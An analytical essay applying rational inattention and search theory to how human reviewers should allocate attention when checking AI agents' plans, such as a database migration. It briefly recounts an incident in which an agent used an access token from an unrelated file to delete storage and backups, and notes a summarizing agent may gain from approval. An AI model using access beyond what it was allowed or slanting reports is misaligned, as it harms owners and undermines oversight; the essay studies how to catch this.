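Reading takes real reviewers time and effort. Matějka and McKay show in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that a person who chooses information optimally never receives two different signals that lead to the same action, because merging the two would leave the action unchanged and give the person less to process. The proof works for any measure of effort under which a more informative signal, in Blackwell's sense, takes more effort to process.

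One way to measure a reviewer's effort is to count the yes-or-no questions they ask. A reviewer who asks only whether the backup is on the doomed disk asks one. A reviewer who also asks, whenever the answer is no, whether anyone has verified the backup asks 1.96 on average. The second question nearly doubles the effort and never changes the verdict.

A reviewer who must either approve or reject a plan therefore needs only a signal with two possible values. Maćkowiak and colleagues also conclude that, with two actions available, learning how much better one is than the other wastes attention. Once the reviewer knows that the migration would wipe its own backup, the verdict is the same whether the firm would lose 900 or 9,000. The size of the loss matters only while the reviewer is unsure, because it helps to set the threshold.

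Taken literally, the theory makes the ideal summary a single word, "approve" or "reject". But then whoever writes the summary makes the whole judgement, and the reviewer cannot tell whether it was made carefully. The theory accounts for the effort of reading the summary but assumes the summary is accurate, which is a large assumption when the agent writing it may gain from approval. A more useful summary gives the few facts that determine the verdict, so that reviewers can decide for themselves and check any of those facts against the plan.

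### The verdict-flip test

A reviewer can test a summary by listing the details that would change the verdict if they were different, then checking that the summary gives each one. For the migration, if we no longer assume that only the backup can go wrong, the list might begin with the first three rows below.

| Detail | Suppose instead that | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the backup | it is on the disk to be wiped | flips to reject |
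| Treatment of accented names | the script drops those customers | flips to reject |
| Timing of the deletion | the agent deletes the old database before checking the copy | flips to reject |
| Order of copying | the agent copies the invoices before the addresses | stays at approve |
| Language of the scripts | the agent uses Python instead of SQL | stays at approve |

The summary "Back up, then migrate overnight" fails because it gives none of the first three details. Three more short lines would be enough for it to pass, and the last two details don't belong in it.

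The reviewer should write the list before opening the summary, because starting from the summary makes it easy to check only the details it mentions. The ten flawed plans in the firm's file are a good source for it, since each has at least one detail that should have changed a verdict. If the reviewer is inclined to reject the plan, the list should contain the details that would make the plan acceptable.

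Each line in the summary has to settle the detail, not just mention the subject. "The backup follows company policy" doesn't establish where the backup is unless the policy specifies a location and the reviewer knows it. If a detail is missing, the reviewer should treat it as unknown rather than assume the safe answer. The loss formula gives the upper limit on what finding out is worth. Asking the agent for one line or searching the plan for the word "backup" usually takes much less effort than that limit would justify.

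### Whether agents know which facts matter

Agents could in principle run this test themselves and send the right lines unprompted. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures a related ability with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator holds facts that are missing from both. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing.

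The researchers used optimisation software to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. Their measure, called regret, is

regret = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not)

An agent that does not know whether the fact holds can pick the plan whose worse case is least bad. Regret is the loss in that worse case, and it is zero when one plan is best either way. In one task, a company that blends candy has an out-of-date price for glucose syrup in its records. Correcting the price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so the regret is zero. A manager would want to know about the $450 drop, but it doesn't affect which blend to approve.

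The benchmark also includes "twins", which are facts that resemble the important ones but have zero regret. In a task with two vehicles, vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan. An agent that reasons about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 first, while one that asks about everything will learn both facts equally often.

The four language models tested came closer to the second pattern. Their first plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of the tasks when they had every fact from the start, and on 58% to 98% when they had to ask. One model asked almost nothing. Before submitting a first plan, the other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small preference for the facts that mattered disappeared on the 17 largest tasks that could be solved exactly. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the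 strongest of the four, asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

Tang and colleagues describe their work as ongoing, and they ran each task only once per model, with a simulated operator calibrated on 79 sessions with 19 people. They also tested the questions agents ask, and an agent might be better at choosing what to tell a reviewer. Still, an agent that cannot pick out the facts that would change its own plan may also misjudge which details its summary needs, so the reviewer should list those details.

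In the human sessions, after an agent submitted a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong. A reviewer who rejects a plan should give the specific reason, such as the backup's location.

Ask2Decide also shows that the verdict-flip test can miss important details because it changes only one at a time. In the task with two vehicles, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride caused zero regret for an agent that knew only the records. Once the agent knew all the other hidden facts, the regret was 0.141, on a scale where 1 is the loss from an unworkable plan. For the return time of vehicle 1, regret fell from 0.353 to 0.007. The migration has similar combinations. An unreadable backup does no harm if the copy is good, and a bad copy can be fixed if the backup is readable, but the two together destroy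 the records. A reviewer who varies each detail alone will find that neither flips the verdict. It helps to go through the list again, assuming that the main safeguard has already failed.

Regret also doesn't account for how likely a fact is. A reviewer without time to check every missing detail should rank them with the loss formula, which includes both the probability and the size of the loss.

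### When a sufficient summary stops being sufficient

A summary that passes the test is enough for one reviewer choosing between two verdicts on one occasion. A reviewer who can also edit the plan may need more. In the model that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, an optimal reader ends up with as many different posteriors as there are actions to choose from, so a new action can make a previously worthless detail valuable. Suppose one plan in ten copies the records while the payroll is running, which lowers the payoff from 100 to 70. A reviewer who can only approve or reject should approve either way, so learning the start time is worth nothing. If the reviewer can move the start, and doing so lowers the payoff by 5, learning the start time gains 25 in one plan out of ten, or 2.5 per plan on average, which is worth about twelve minutes of reading.

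Attaching a condition to approval can also make a detail unnecessary. Suppose the reviewer can require the agent to leave the old disk untouched for a week, which lowers the payoff by 2. Approval then has a payoff of 98 wherever the backup is, and the line giving the backup's location is worth about 2 instead of 36. Railway has since built a weaker version of this condition into its service. Its staff explain in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that a two-day grace period, which already applied to deletions from the dashboard, now covers the kind of command that the PocketOS agent used.

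Reviewers with different thresholds may also need different summaries. Suppose a colleague summarizes the plan as a recommendation, using the 10% threshold. The recommendation would be "approve" whether the plan had a 4% or a 0.5% chance of a flaw. A reviewer whose threshold is 1%, because the database holds the only copy of the tax records, should reject the plan at 4% and approve it at 0.5%, but can't tell from the recommendation which chance it has.

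Blackwell's 1951 paper contains a remedy. He proved that, for any decision, a person who sees only the posterior that an experiment would produce from equal prior probabilities can choose as well as someone who sees the full result. With two states, that posterior is a single number. In the firm's file, the rollback reading found a gap eight times as often in flawed plans as in sound ones, so with equal priors, a gap gives odds of 8 to 1 that the plan is flawed. A reviewer with a 5% prior starts from odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies by 8 to get 8 to 19, or about 30%, which matches the count from the file. A reviewer with a 4% prior gets 25%. Each can then apply their own threshold, provided they agree on what counts as a flaw and trust whoever worked out the odds.

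Details that are irrelevant tonight may matter later. Whether the agent verified the backup does not affect the verdict, but a firm that records only "approved" will never discover that the agent skips verification in at least 6% of its plans. An investigator who has to explain a failure will need the scripts themselves, which nobody can recover from the summary. Since storage costs little and attention is scarce, the firm should keep all forty pages even if the reviewer reads five lines.

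The hardest case is a danger that nobody thought to list. The PocketOS agent used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he had no idea it could also delete storage, so he could not have put that danger on a list of details to check. Maćkowiak and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prior does more harm when people choose what to attend to, because it misdirects their attention as well as their beliefs. They expect their model to describe repeated decisions best. Drivers know where to look for traffic signs, but are unlikely to pick out the most useful information when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. A firm's hundredth migration is more like watching for signs than its first migration with a new hosting provider is.

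The firm's record gives a rough estimate of the risk that remains after reading a summary. Suppose that 2 of the 10 flawed plans on file had flaws that no reviewer would have listed beforehand. At a 4% prior, a summary that settles every listed detail would still leave about a 0.8% chance of a flaw and an expected loss of about 7, which would justify at most a little over half an hour of reading beyond the list. Some of that time could go on checking with the hosting provider what the agent's access tokens allow it to delete. That check would have revealed the problem with the PocketOS token even if nobody had guessed how an agent might use it.

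## How much attention a verdict deserves

Evaluating one reading at a time, as with the five minutes on the copy check, doesn't settle how accurate the reviewer should try to be overall. Rational inattention starts from that question. The reviewer decides how often they are willing to be wrong about each kind of plan, then spends the attention needed for that accuracy on whatever reading provides it.

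### Choosing how often to be wrong

For the purpose of a verdict, any reading can be described by how often a reviewer who relies on it approves a sound plan and how often they approve a flawed one. For the five-minute reading, these rates are 95% and 40%. In the static model that Maćkowiak and colleagues set out, the reviewer can choose any pair of rates. An optimal reviewer needs only one signal per verdict, so these two rates are enough to describe the reading.

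The price of a signal depends on how much uncertainty it removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a plan with probability p of a flaw is

H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Entropy is 0 when the reviewer is certain and highest, at 0.693, when p is 50%. The unit is the nat, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth 0.693 nats. At the 4% prior for tonight's plan, entropy is 0.168. After the five-minute reading it averages 0.127, because the probability of a flaw is then either 33% or 1.7%. The difference of 0.041 nats is the mutual information between the reading and the state of the plan. The reviewer pays λ for each nat, so they choose the two approval rates to maximise

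expected payoff − λ × mutual information

Matějka and McKay solved this problem for any finite set of actions. With two verdicts, their formula for the odds of approving a given kind of plan becomes

ln(odds of approval) = (payoff from approving − payoff from rejecting) / λ + ln(q / (1 − q))

where q is the share of all plans that the reviewer approves. The last term is the bias. It is the same for sound and flawed plans, and it depends on the prior, the payoffs and λ.

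To derive the formula, suppose the reviewer makes approval slightly more likely for one kind of plan. The gain is the payoff difference for that kind. The extra attention required, measured in the same units as the payoff, is λ times the gap between the log-odds of approving that kind and the log-odds of approving plans in general. This is because a verdict needs more reading the more closely it follows the plan's quality, and none if it ignores quality. At the best strategy the gain equals the extra attention, and rearranging gives the formula.

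Economists have long used the same S-shaped curve, called the logit, to predict choices such as taking the bus or the train. They usually attribute the randomness in these choices to tastes they can't observe, but in the rational inattention model it comes from people deciding how carefully to look.

### The migration plan at λ = 200

Let λ be 200 per nat, another invented figure. Approving a sound plan gains 100, which is 0.5 when divided by λ, and approving a flawed one loses 900, which is −4.5. By Bayes' rule, the formula then fixes how much more common each kind of plan is among the approved plans than among the rejected ones. If a is the share of approved plans that are flawed, and r the share of rejected plans that are flawed,

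1 − a = e^0.5 × (1 − r) ≈ 1.649 × (1 − r)

a = e^−4.5 × r ≈ 0.0111 × r

These two equations have one solution, a = 0.44% and r = 39.6%. The reviewer approves the plan once the probability of a flaw falls to 0.44%, rejects it once the probability rises to 39.6%, and keeps reading in between.

Those two figures are also the limits of the range in which reading is worthwhile. The two posteriors must average out to the prior, and no average of 0.44% and 39.6% can be lower than 0.44% or higher than 39.6%. A reviewer with a prior below 0.44% therefore approves the plan unread, and one with a prior above 39.6% rejects it unread. For any gain G and loss L, the limits are

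r = (e^(G/λ) − 1) / (e^(G/λ) − e^(−L/λ)) and a = e^(−L/λ) × r

This range of priors is wider than the one for the five-minute reading, which could change the verdict only between 0.9% and 21%. At a prior of 0.6%, that reading raises too many false alarms for the reviewer to act on them. A reviewer who can choose any signal looks instead for rarer and more damning evidence.

Tonight's prior of 4% is well inside the range. For the posteriors to average 4%, the reviewer must approve 90.9% of plans, so the overall odds of approval are 10 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 1.649 gives 16.5 to 1 for a sound plan, and multiplying them by 0.0111 gives 1 to 9 for a flawed one. Out of 1,000 plans like this, the reviewer rejects 55 of the 960 sound ones, or 5.7%, and approves 4 of the 40 flawed ones, or 10%. The average payoff is 86.9. Subtracting 16.2 for the 0.081 nats of information the reviewer takes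 in per plan leaves 70.7, compared with 60 for approving everything unread.

The five-minute reading left more than that, a total of 75.8, because it was worth 16.8 and cost 1. But a cost of 1 for 0.041 nats is only 24 per nat, and a reviewer who could buy all information at that price would catch practically every flaw in twenty minutes. Nobody can do that with a plan that takes most of the night to read. Flaws show up easily in the copy check, and λ has to cover information that is harder to find. At 200 per nat, the five-minute reading would cost 8.3, as if the reviewer's time were worth about 100 an hour. It would then add 8.5 to the payoff from approving unread, and the ten-minute rollback reading would add 9.1, while the optimal strategy adds 10.7. A firm can estimate its reviewers' λ from their past verdicts, but until it does, 200 is only an illustration.

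### Large mistakes are rarer than small ones

The calculation so far assumes that every flawed plan would lose 900, but the formula covers plans with any payoff. Suppose a few plans in the pile would lose other amounts, and that they are too rare to affect the bias. The reviewer approves 90% of the plans that would lose 20, 79% of those that would lose 200, half of those that would lose 460, and only about one in 2,000 of those that would lose 2,000. In the hiring example that Maćkowiak and colleagues use, the employer likewise rarely turns away an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but often misjudges borderline applicants.

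A reviewer's many small errors are therefore weak evidence of carelessness. However, the prediction assumes that reading exposes a disaster as readily as a nuisance, and a script that destroys the records may be no easier to spot than one that misspells a column heading.

Raising the stakes makes the reviewer more accurate. If both payoffs double, to 200 and −1,800, the reviewer behaves as if λ had halved. They take in about 50% more information, misses fall from 10% to 0.2%, and false rejections fall from 5.7% to 2.4%. The prior below which they stop reading drops to less than 0.01%.

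This would not happen if the reviewer had a fixed amount of attention to spend, as in Sims's original version. A reviewer with one plan and a ten o'clock deadline would use all the available time whatever the stakes, so doubling both payoffs would change nothing. Matějka and McKay note that the formula still holds, with λ as the value of a little more capacity. A firm that wants its reviewers to respond to the stakes has to let them spend longer on some plans.

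### Better agents, less reading

The table gives the reviewer's best strategy for different priors, with the payoffs and λ unchanged.

| Prior | Flawed plans missed | Sound plans rejected | Attention cost per plan | Flawed plans approved, per 1,000 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 43% | 0.9% | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 4% | 10% | 5.7% | 16.2 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 16% | 28.0 | 3.3 |
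| 20% | 1.1% | 38% | 30.2 | 2.2 |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If the vendor improves the agent so that 1% of its plans are flawed instead of 10%, the number of flawed plans approved rises from 3.3 to 4.3 per thousand submitted. The reviewer stops reading once the probability of a flaw is down to 0.44%, so 0.44% of approved plans are flawed whichever agent wrote them, and the better agent gets more plans approved. The firm still benefits, because it approves more sound plans and uses less attention, and its average net payoff rises from 44 to 90.5. Further improvement reduces the number of flawed plans the firm carries out only once the agent's error rate falls below 0.44%. At that point the reviewer approves every plan without reading it.

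With these payoffs, the reviewer is right to stop reading plans. A thousand plans, four of them flawed, bring in 99,600 and lose 3,600. But a reviewer who approves plans unread also stops learning how good the agent is. If the vendor replaces the model behind it and the error rate climbs back to 4%, the first sign will be a failed migration. Reading a few plans at random would take little time and would give an earlier warning.

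The reviewer's prior also affects how they treat an individual plan. A sound plan is almost three times as likely to be rejected if it comes from an agent with a 10% error rate rather than a 4% one. A flawed plan is three times as likely to be approved if it comes from the more reliable agent. The same mechanism in the hiring example turns a small difference between groups of applicants into a larger one, because the employer looks less closely at applicants from a group they expect to accept. Past a certain point the employer stops looking and accepts everyone in the favoured group.

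### Adding a machine that checks the plan

A firm might try to save its reviewers' attention by having a second program check each plan first. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a rationally inattentive person who receives a machine's assessment that takes no attention to read. The machine is accurate but incomplete. One of its two answers settles the question, and the other only shifts the odds, so the person must still decide whether to investigate further. In the main model, the person gains equally from being right in either state.

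Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers the person's overall accuracy or their payoff after the cost of attention. But if the person would investigate whether or not they had the machine's inconclusive answer, having it always makes false positives more common and false negatives less common. A false positive here means wrongly reaching the conclusion that the inconclusive answer favours.

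When a machine checks plans first, which of the reviewer's errors becomes more common depends on what the machine can prove. Suppose a checker finds half of all flawed plans and never raises a false alarm. It stops 20 of the 40 flawed plans in every 1,000, and the chance of a flaw in the rest falls to about 2%, so the reviewer reads less. With the migration payoffs and λ = 200, attention falls from 16.2 to 8.8 per plan, sound plans rejected fall from 55 to 24 per 1,000, and the net payoff rises from 70.7 to 81. But the reviewer now misses 4.1 flawed plans instead of 4.0. The checker would have to find about 90% of flawed plans for fewer to get through. If the reviewer read the remaining plans as carefully as before, missing one flawed plan in ten, only 2 would get through. A firm that buys a checker to prevent failures should therefore tell its reviewers to keep reading as carefully, or recognize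 that its figure of 900 for a failure was too low.

The opposite kind of checker can prove that a plan is sound but not that it is flawed. ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023), a press release from the school where two of the paper's authors work, describes a medical example. With a machine's help, the doctor is more accurate overall and misdiagnoses fewer sick patients. But when the disease is rare and time is short, the doctor also diagnoses more healthy people as ill and has to work harder.

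The same can happen with plans. Suppose 0.4% of plans are flawed, so that the reviewer would approve them all unread, and a checker clears 90% of the sound ones. That leaves 104 plans in every 1,000, including all 4 flawed ones, and each now has a 3.9% chance of a flaw. The reviewer starts reading again and rejects 3.6 of the 4 flawed plans and about 5.5 sound ones. Attention rises from nothing to 1.6 per submitted plan. The payoff still improves by about 1 per plan, but here even the total number of wrong verdicts rises, from 4 to about 6 per 1,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem about accuracy, which assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false rejection, a policy that produces more errors can have a higher payoff.

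In the model, the machine adds to a person's effort when attention is scarcest. Boyacı and colleagues prove in their appendix that the machine makes the person work harder once λ passes a certain level, until λ is so high that they would not investigate in any case. This holds unless the machine's inconclusive answer leaves the person closer to certainty than before. A checker is therefore most likely to add work for a reviewer who is already overworked. The appendix also covers a person who only partly trusts the machine, so that neither answer settles the question. In that case the machine still never lowers accuracy, but it can make either kind of error more common.

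These results are theorems about an ideal reader. They also assume that the machine's conclusive answer is never wrong, which is a strong assumption for a checker built on the same language model as the agent, since the two may overlook the same flaws.

### Can a limited mind solve this problem?

Someone too busy to read a forty-page plan won't solve equations to find the best way to pay attention to it, since that looks harder than reading the plan. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory describes people as if they had solved the problem. A person may work out a good strategy once and reuse it, or learn one through experience, as a recruiter who goes through hundreds of CVs a day learns which lines to look at.

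Plan reviewers have less chance to learn from experience. At a 4% prior and λ = 200, a reviewer misses 4 flawed plans in every 1,000, so after 200 plans they have, on average, less than one miss to learn from. They learn even less from false rejections, because nobody carries out a rejected plan to see whether it would have worked. The reply suits the firm better than the reviewer, because the firm can do the calculation once and tell its reviewers when they may stop reading.

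The reviewer in the model also has a prior, and critics ask how a busy person could have an accurate one. The model can describe what the reviewer does even if the prior is wrong, but a wrong prior can lead them to miss more flawed plans. For example, a reviewer might believe that 1% of plans are flawed when the true figure is 4%. If they follow the table for 1%, they miss 43% of flawed plans instead of 10%, or 17 plans in every 1,000 instead of 4. A fixed procedure is less sensitive to this mistake. The five-minute reading catches 60% of flawed plans whatever the reviewer believes about the agent, and at a prior of 1% a reviewer who finds a problem should still reject the plan.

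Rational inattention can be tested if λ is fixed, despite the complaint that a theory in which people choose their own mistakes could explain any mistake. The theory uses a reviewer's errors at one prior to predict their errors at every other prior and for every other set of payoffs. If the share of flawed plans among those they approve changes a lot when the agent improves, either λ has changed or the model is wrong. The theory becomes much harder to refute if researchers can choose a new cost function for each case.

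### Does entropy measure reading?

Mutual information came from telecommunications, and *Informational stress in cognitive systems*, a review, points out that Shannon designed entropy to describe uncertainty in communication, not meaning or relevance. Defenders of mutual information still have a good argument for using it. If a person can ask any yes-or-no question and each takes the same effort, the average number of questions needed is roughly proportional to the mutual information. Maćkowiak and colleagues treat it as a convenient benchmark but say it is "certainly not universally valid".

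They illustrate the weakness of entropy with coloured balls. Telling whether a display has 49 or 51 balls of one colour is much harder than telling whether it has 10 or 90. Measured by entropy, both tasks take the same attention, since each has two possible answers. This would be reasonable if the person could ask somebody who knew which colour was more common, but not if they had to count. Reviewing a plan is similar. "Does the plan delete the old database before checking the copy?" and "Does line 212 of the script drop accented letters?" are both yes-or-no questions, but the reviewer can answer the first from a list of steps and may need an hour with the code to answer the second. If the reviewer can put both questions to the agent and trust its answers, the difference in effort shrinks.

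Measuring attention by entropy also assumes that someone can learn that a group contains a fault without learning anything about which member has it. A reviewer usually discovers that a plan is flawed by finding the flaw. If a flaw would be equally likely to be in any of 30 scripts, learning whether there is one takes 0.168 nats and learning where it is takes another 0.136. A reviewer who can't learn one without the other therefore has to process nearly twice as much information as the model assumes.

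The firm's own readings also fit the model poorly. At 12 an hour and a 4% prior, the five-minute reading costs 24 per nat and the ten-minute rollback reading costs 40, although the model assumes the same cost per nat, λ, for both. Mutual information also depends on the prior. If only 0.5% of plans are flawed, the same five-minute reading provides 0.0056 nats instead of 0.041, so its cost in the model falls to about a seventh, even though it takes just as long.

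Economists have proposed several replacements. Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz developed a cost function with constant marginal costs, under which two independent readings cost the sum of what each would cost alone. With entropy, a second five-minute reading as good as the first would cost a quarter less, because the first already removed some of the uncertainty. Frank Huettner, Tamer Boyacı and Yalçın Akçay let information about some options cost more than information about others, as when one part of a plan is in plain English and another is in code. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford derived a cost from the way people gather evidence piece by piece before deciding.

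Another option is to model the cost of attention moment by moment. In *Working memory and attention in choice*, the cost at each moment is the total attention the person is giving to the options, raised to a power greater than 1. Concentrating hard for a short time therefore has a higher total cost than spreading the same effort over a longer time, so a reviewer with this cost would do better to read steadily than to rush just before the deadline.

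Maćkowiak and colleagues argue that the choice of cost function matters for the details of behaviour but much less for its general direction. For plan review, this seems right for some predictions and doubtful for others. Any cost that doesn't shrink to nothing will produce priors at which reading isn't worthwhile, and under most cost functions higher stakes will make a reviewer read more. The prediction of a constant 0.44% flaw rate among approved plans is less secure, because it assumes a reviewer who can choose any signal and stop at exactly the right level of confidence. If the reviewer could only do the five-minute reading, approved plans would have a 1.7% chance of a flaw at a 4% prior and a 0.4% chance at a 1% prior, so most of the agent's improvement would result in safer approved plans.

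Sometimes only one kind of information is available. Sims gave the example of a prospector who can find out whether there is oil underground only by drilling a test well. The drilling costs the same however much the prospector learns from it. A trial run of the migration on a copy of the database is similar, and the reviewer should count the time and effort it takes, as with the readings in the earlier examples.

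The theory suits repeated decisions best, so a reviewer should not use its cut-offs to decide whether to open a kind of plan they have never seen. On a first migration with a new hosting provider, for example, nobody knows how likely the plan is to be flawed or which pages are informative. A reviewer who approves it without reading because 0.4% of earlier plans were flawed is relying on a figure from a different kind of plan.

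## Which parts of the plan to read closely

Rational inattention describes how accurate a verdict should be, but a reviewer with twenty minutes still has to choose which pages to open. The next minute should go to the part of the plan where this product is largest:

(chance of a fault not yet found) × (loss if the fault passes) × (chance that a minute of reading finds it)

The reviewer should stop when even the largest product is below what a minute of their time is worth.

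Suppose the firm's agent submits a second plan, to replace an old loyalty scheme. The agent will delete the members' old accounts, sign a contract with a vendor to run the new scheme, and send every member a message. The damage from a fault in one part does not depend on what happens in the others. The reviewer can have any fault repaired at almost no cost, so finding one does not mean rejecting the plan. The figures are again invented.

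| Part | Chance of a fault | Loss if it passes | Finding rate per minute | Product at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion step | 3% | 900 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Vendor contract | 10% | 200 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Message wording | 30% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The message is the part most likely to contain a fault and the easiest to check, but it comes last in the reading order because a clumsy sentence does so little harm. The deletion step comes first, although it is fine 97 times out of 100.

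### How reading finds faults

The rule comes from search theory. Hong (2026) recounts in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* that the theory began in a US Navy research group looking for hostile submarines in the Second World War. Koopman (1957) completed the published version, which tells a searcher how to divide limited effort among the places where a target might be.

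The theory needs a curve that gives the chance of success for each amount of effort. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) derives one for an aircraft that flies over an area at random, and the same steps work for a reader. Divide t minutes of reading into n short stretches, and suppose that each stretch has an independent chance rt/n of landing on the fault, where r is the finding rate. The chance that every stretch misses is (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rt) as the stretches get shorter. Hence

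chance of finding the fault in t minutes = 1 − e^(−rt)

At a detection rate of 0.1 per minute, a reader finds 63% of faults in ten minutes, 86% in twenty and 95% in thirty. Each further ten minutes finds 63% of the remaining faults, so it adds less than the ten minutes before.

This curve describes a reader who skims and rereads. A reader who goes through the pages in order and overlooks nothing would find every fault in the first ten minutes. The Coast Guard treats these two cases, random search and perfect search, as the lower and upper limits of an organised search, and its usual model of a search by eye falls between them. For the same effort, the random search finds 63% of objects, the search by eye 79% and the perfect search 100%. But the Coast Guard also suggests that the random curve may be the most realistic for actual operations, because so much goes wrong in them.

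Reviewers' detection curves are harder to find. *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* reports an experiment in which 28 people looked for targets in images. An exponential curve fitted their search times closely, with an R² of 0.946, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fitted curve rises from zero only after about 53 seconds, which suggests that people need time to get their bearings before they find anything. A reader of an unfamiliar script probably needs much longer.

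That delay matters because the rule assumes that the first minute on a part is the most productive. In the theorem Hong uses, each extra unit of effort spent on a place must add less than the one before. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) found the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military uses but not for others, and extended the theory to other curves. If a script takes five minutes to understand, the reviewer should judge the value of a fifteen-minute block as a whole, because the first minute alone would look worthless.

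### Dividing twenty minutes

For a part with a chance p of a fault and a loss L, t minutes of reading save on average

p × L × (1 − e^(−rt))

and the next minute adds about p × L × r × e^(−rt). This is the product in the rule, since p × e^(−rt) is the chance that a fault exists and has escaped the reading so far. Whenever one part offers more for the next minute than another, moving a minute to it raises the total. The best division therefore ends with the same return on every part the reviewer has opened and no higher return on any part left closed.

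In the loyalty plan, the return on reading the deletion step starts at 2.7 and drops to the contract's 2.0 after three minutes. From then on the reviewer splits the time evenly between them, since both have the same finding rate. After twenty minutes the reviewer has spent about 11.5 minutes on the deletion step and 8.5 on the contract, and the return on each has fallen to 0.85. The message is the part most likely to be wrong, but its return is only 0.6, so the reviewer wouldn't start reading it until after spending 27 minutes on the other two.

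Dividing the time this way saves 29.9 on average, out of the 50 that finding every fault would save. Splitting the time equally among the three parts would save 25.1, and spending all twenty minutes on the deletion step would save 23.3. Dividing it in proportion to each part's chance of a fault would give the message 14 minutes and save 13.8.

Now suppose that other plans are waiting and each minute is worth 1 elsewhere. Iida (1984) studied a similar problem, in which a searcher pays for each unit of time and earns a reward that depends on which box the target is in. When the rewards are large enough, Iida's searcher should continue until the target turns up. A plan may contain no fault at all, so the reviewer needs a point at which to give up. Setting the return on the next minute equal to its price c gives

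time on a part = ln(p × L × r / c) / r

or about 9.9 minutes for the deletion step and 6.9 for the contract. The reviewer stops with three of the twenty minutes unused, because those minutes would save 2.9 and cost 3.1. At the price used for the migration, 12 an hour or 0.2 a minute, the reviewer would read for 26, 23 and 5.5 minutes, and even the message would get some attention.

These times assume a schedule fixed in advance. If each part has at most one fault, a reviewer who finds it early can stop reading that part and save the remaining minutes. That makes it worth reading a little longer, about 10.1 and 7.5 minutes, when no fault turns up.

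The reviewer does not need to know in advance how long they will read. Under what the Coast Guard calls the additive principle, several small searches, each planned using the results of the previous ones, can match one large search with the same total effort. *Search strategy in a complex and dynamic environment* (2020), on the search for the missing airliner MH370, credits Koopman with the same result. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains it as the searcher gradually accepting lower returns. If a phone call interrupts the reviewer after five minutes, the best split would have been four minutes on the deletion step and one on the contract.

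This way of dividing the reading time is best only by the reviewer's own estimates. Hong shows that a search plan can maximise the searcher's estimated chance of success at every moment and still do worse than another plan throughout, because the target was somewhere the searcher thought unlikely. He also argues that nobody can devise a plan that maximises the true chance at every moment. If the one fault in the loyalty plan is in the message, twenty minutes of reading divided this way will miss it, and a planner with access to the timetable could put a fault there on purpose.

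Errors in the estimates often do limited damage, though. Suppose the reviewer estimates a 3% chance of a fault in the deletion step when the true chance is 1%. Splitting the time into 11.5 and 8.5 minutes then saves 17.6, which is 8% less than the 19.2 that the best split would save.

When two people disagree about the chances, they could average their figures and make one timetable, or make two timetables and combine them. Hong gives examples in which averaging the figures first leads to a lower true chance of success than combining the timetables.

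### Cutting the plan into parts

The agent's headings are a poor guide to the parts of its plan. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source projects. Of these, 54 included implementation steps, 46 identified the files and locations to be changed, 40 covered testing and validation, and 26 covered architecture and design. The proportions may not hold elsewhere, because 66 of the 85 files came from one Salesforce project.

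Headings like these sort information by type. The action that deletes the accounts would be under the implementation steps, the location of the accounts would be under files and locations, and the check that the right accounts were deleted would be under testing. A fault in the deletion may show only when the reviewer compares all three. It is better to treat each action, its target and its test as one part. If the plan has no test for an action, the reviewer can assume a higher chance of a fault in that action before reading it.

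Each part should be small enough that a fault is about equally likely anywhere in it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) makes this case for the review of scientific papers, where a language model gives a first assessment and people check some of it. The paper splits a review into ten aspects. A model may be reliable about the experimental design but very unsure whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, and a reviewer asked to check "quality" would spend time on both. The paper's method sends people to the aspect where the model remains most uncertain.

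That suits their purpose of predicting a paper's average score. Applied to the loyalty plan, it would probably have the reviewer read the message, whose 30% chance of a fault is the most uncertain of the three. But the reviewer has to multiply the uncertainty by the loss.

### What it is worth to settle one question

Health economists rank uncertainties by a measure that includes the loss. When they compare treatments, their models depend on many uncertain figures, such as how often a disease occurs and how well a drug works. The value of perfect information is what it would be worth to know all the figures. The value of partial perfect information is what it would be worth to know some of them exactly while the rest stay uncertain. *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (2019) splits the unknowns into φ, the ones to be learned, and ψ, the others. In the reviewer's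 terms, the measure is then

E over φ [ best average payoff once φ is known ] − best average payoff now

where each average is over whatever remains unknown.

In the loyalty plan, perfect knowledge is worth 27 for the deletion step, 20 for the contract and 3 for the message, which in each case is the chance of a problem times the loss. Real reading is worth less. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) similarly notes that a study that gives imperfect data about a quantity cannot be worth more than perfect knowledge of it. Reading the deletion step for 11.5 minutes saves 18.5 of the possible 27. The value of perfect knowledge does not account for how long the answer takes to find, so a reviewer who ranks parts by it still has to multiply by the finding rate.

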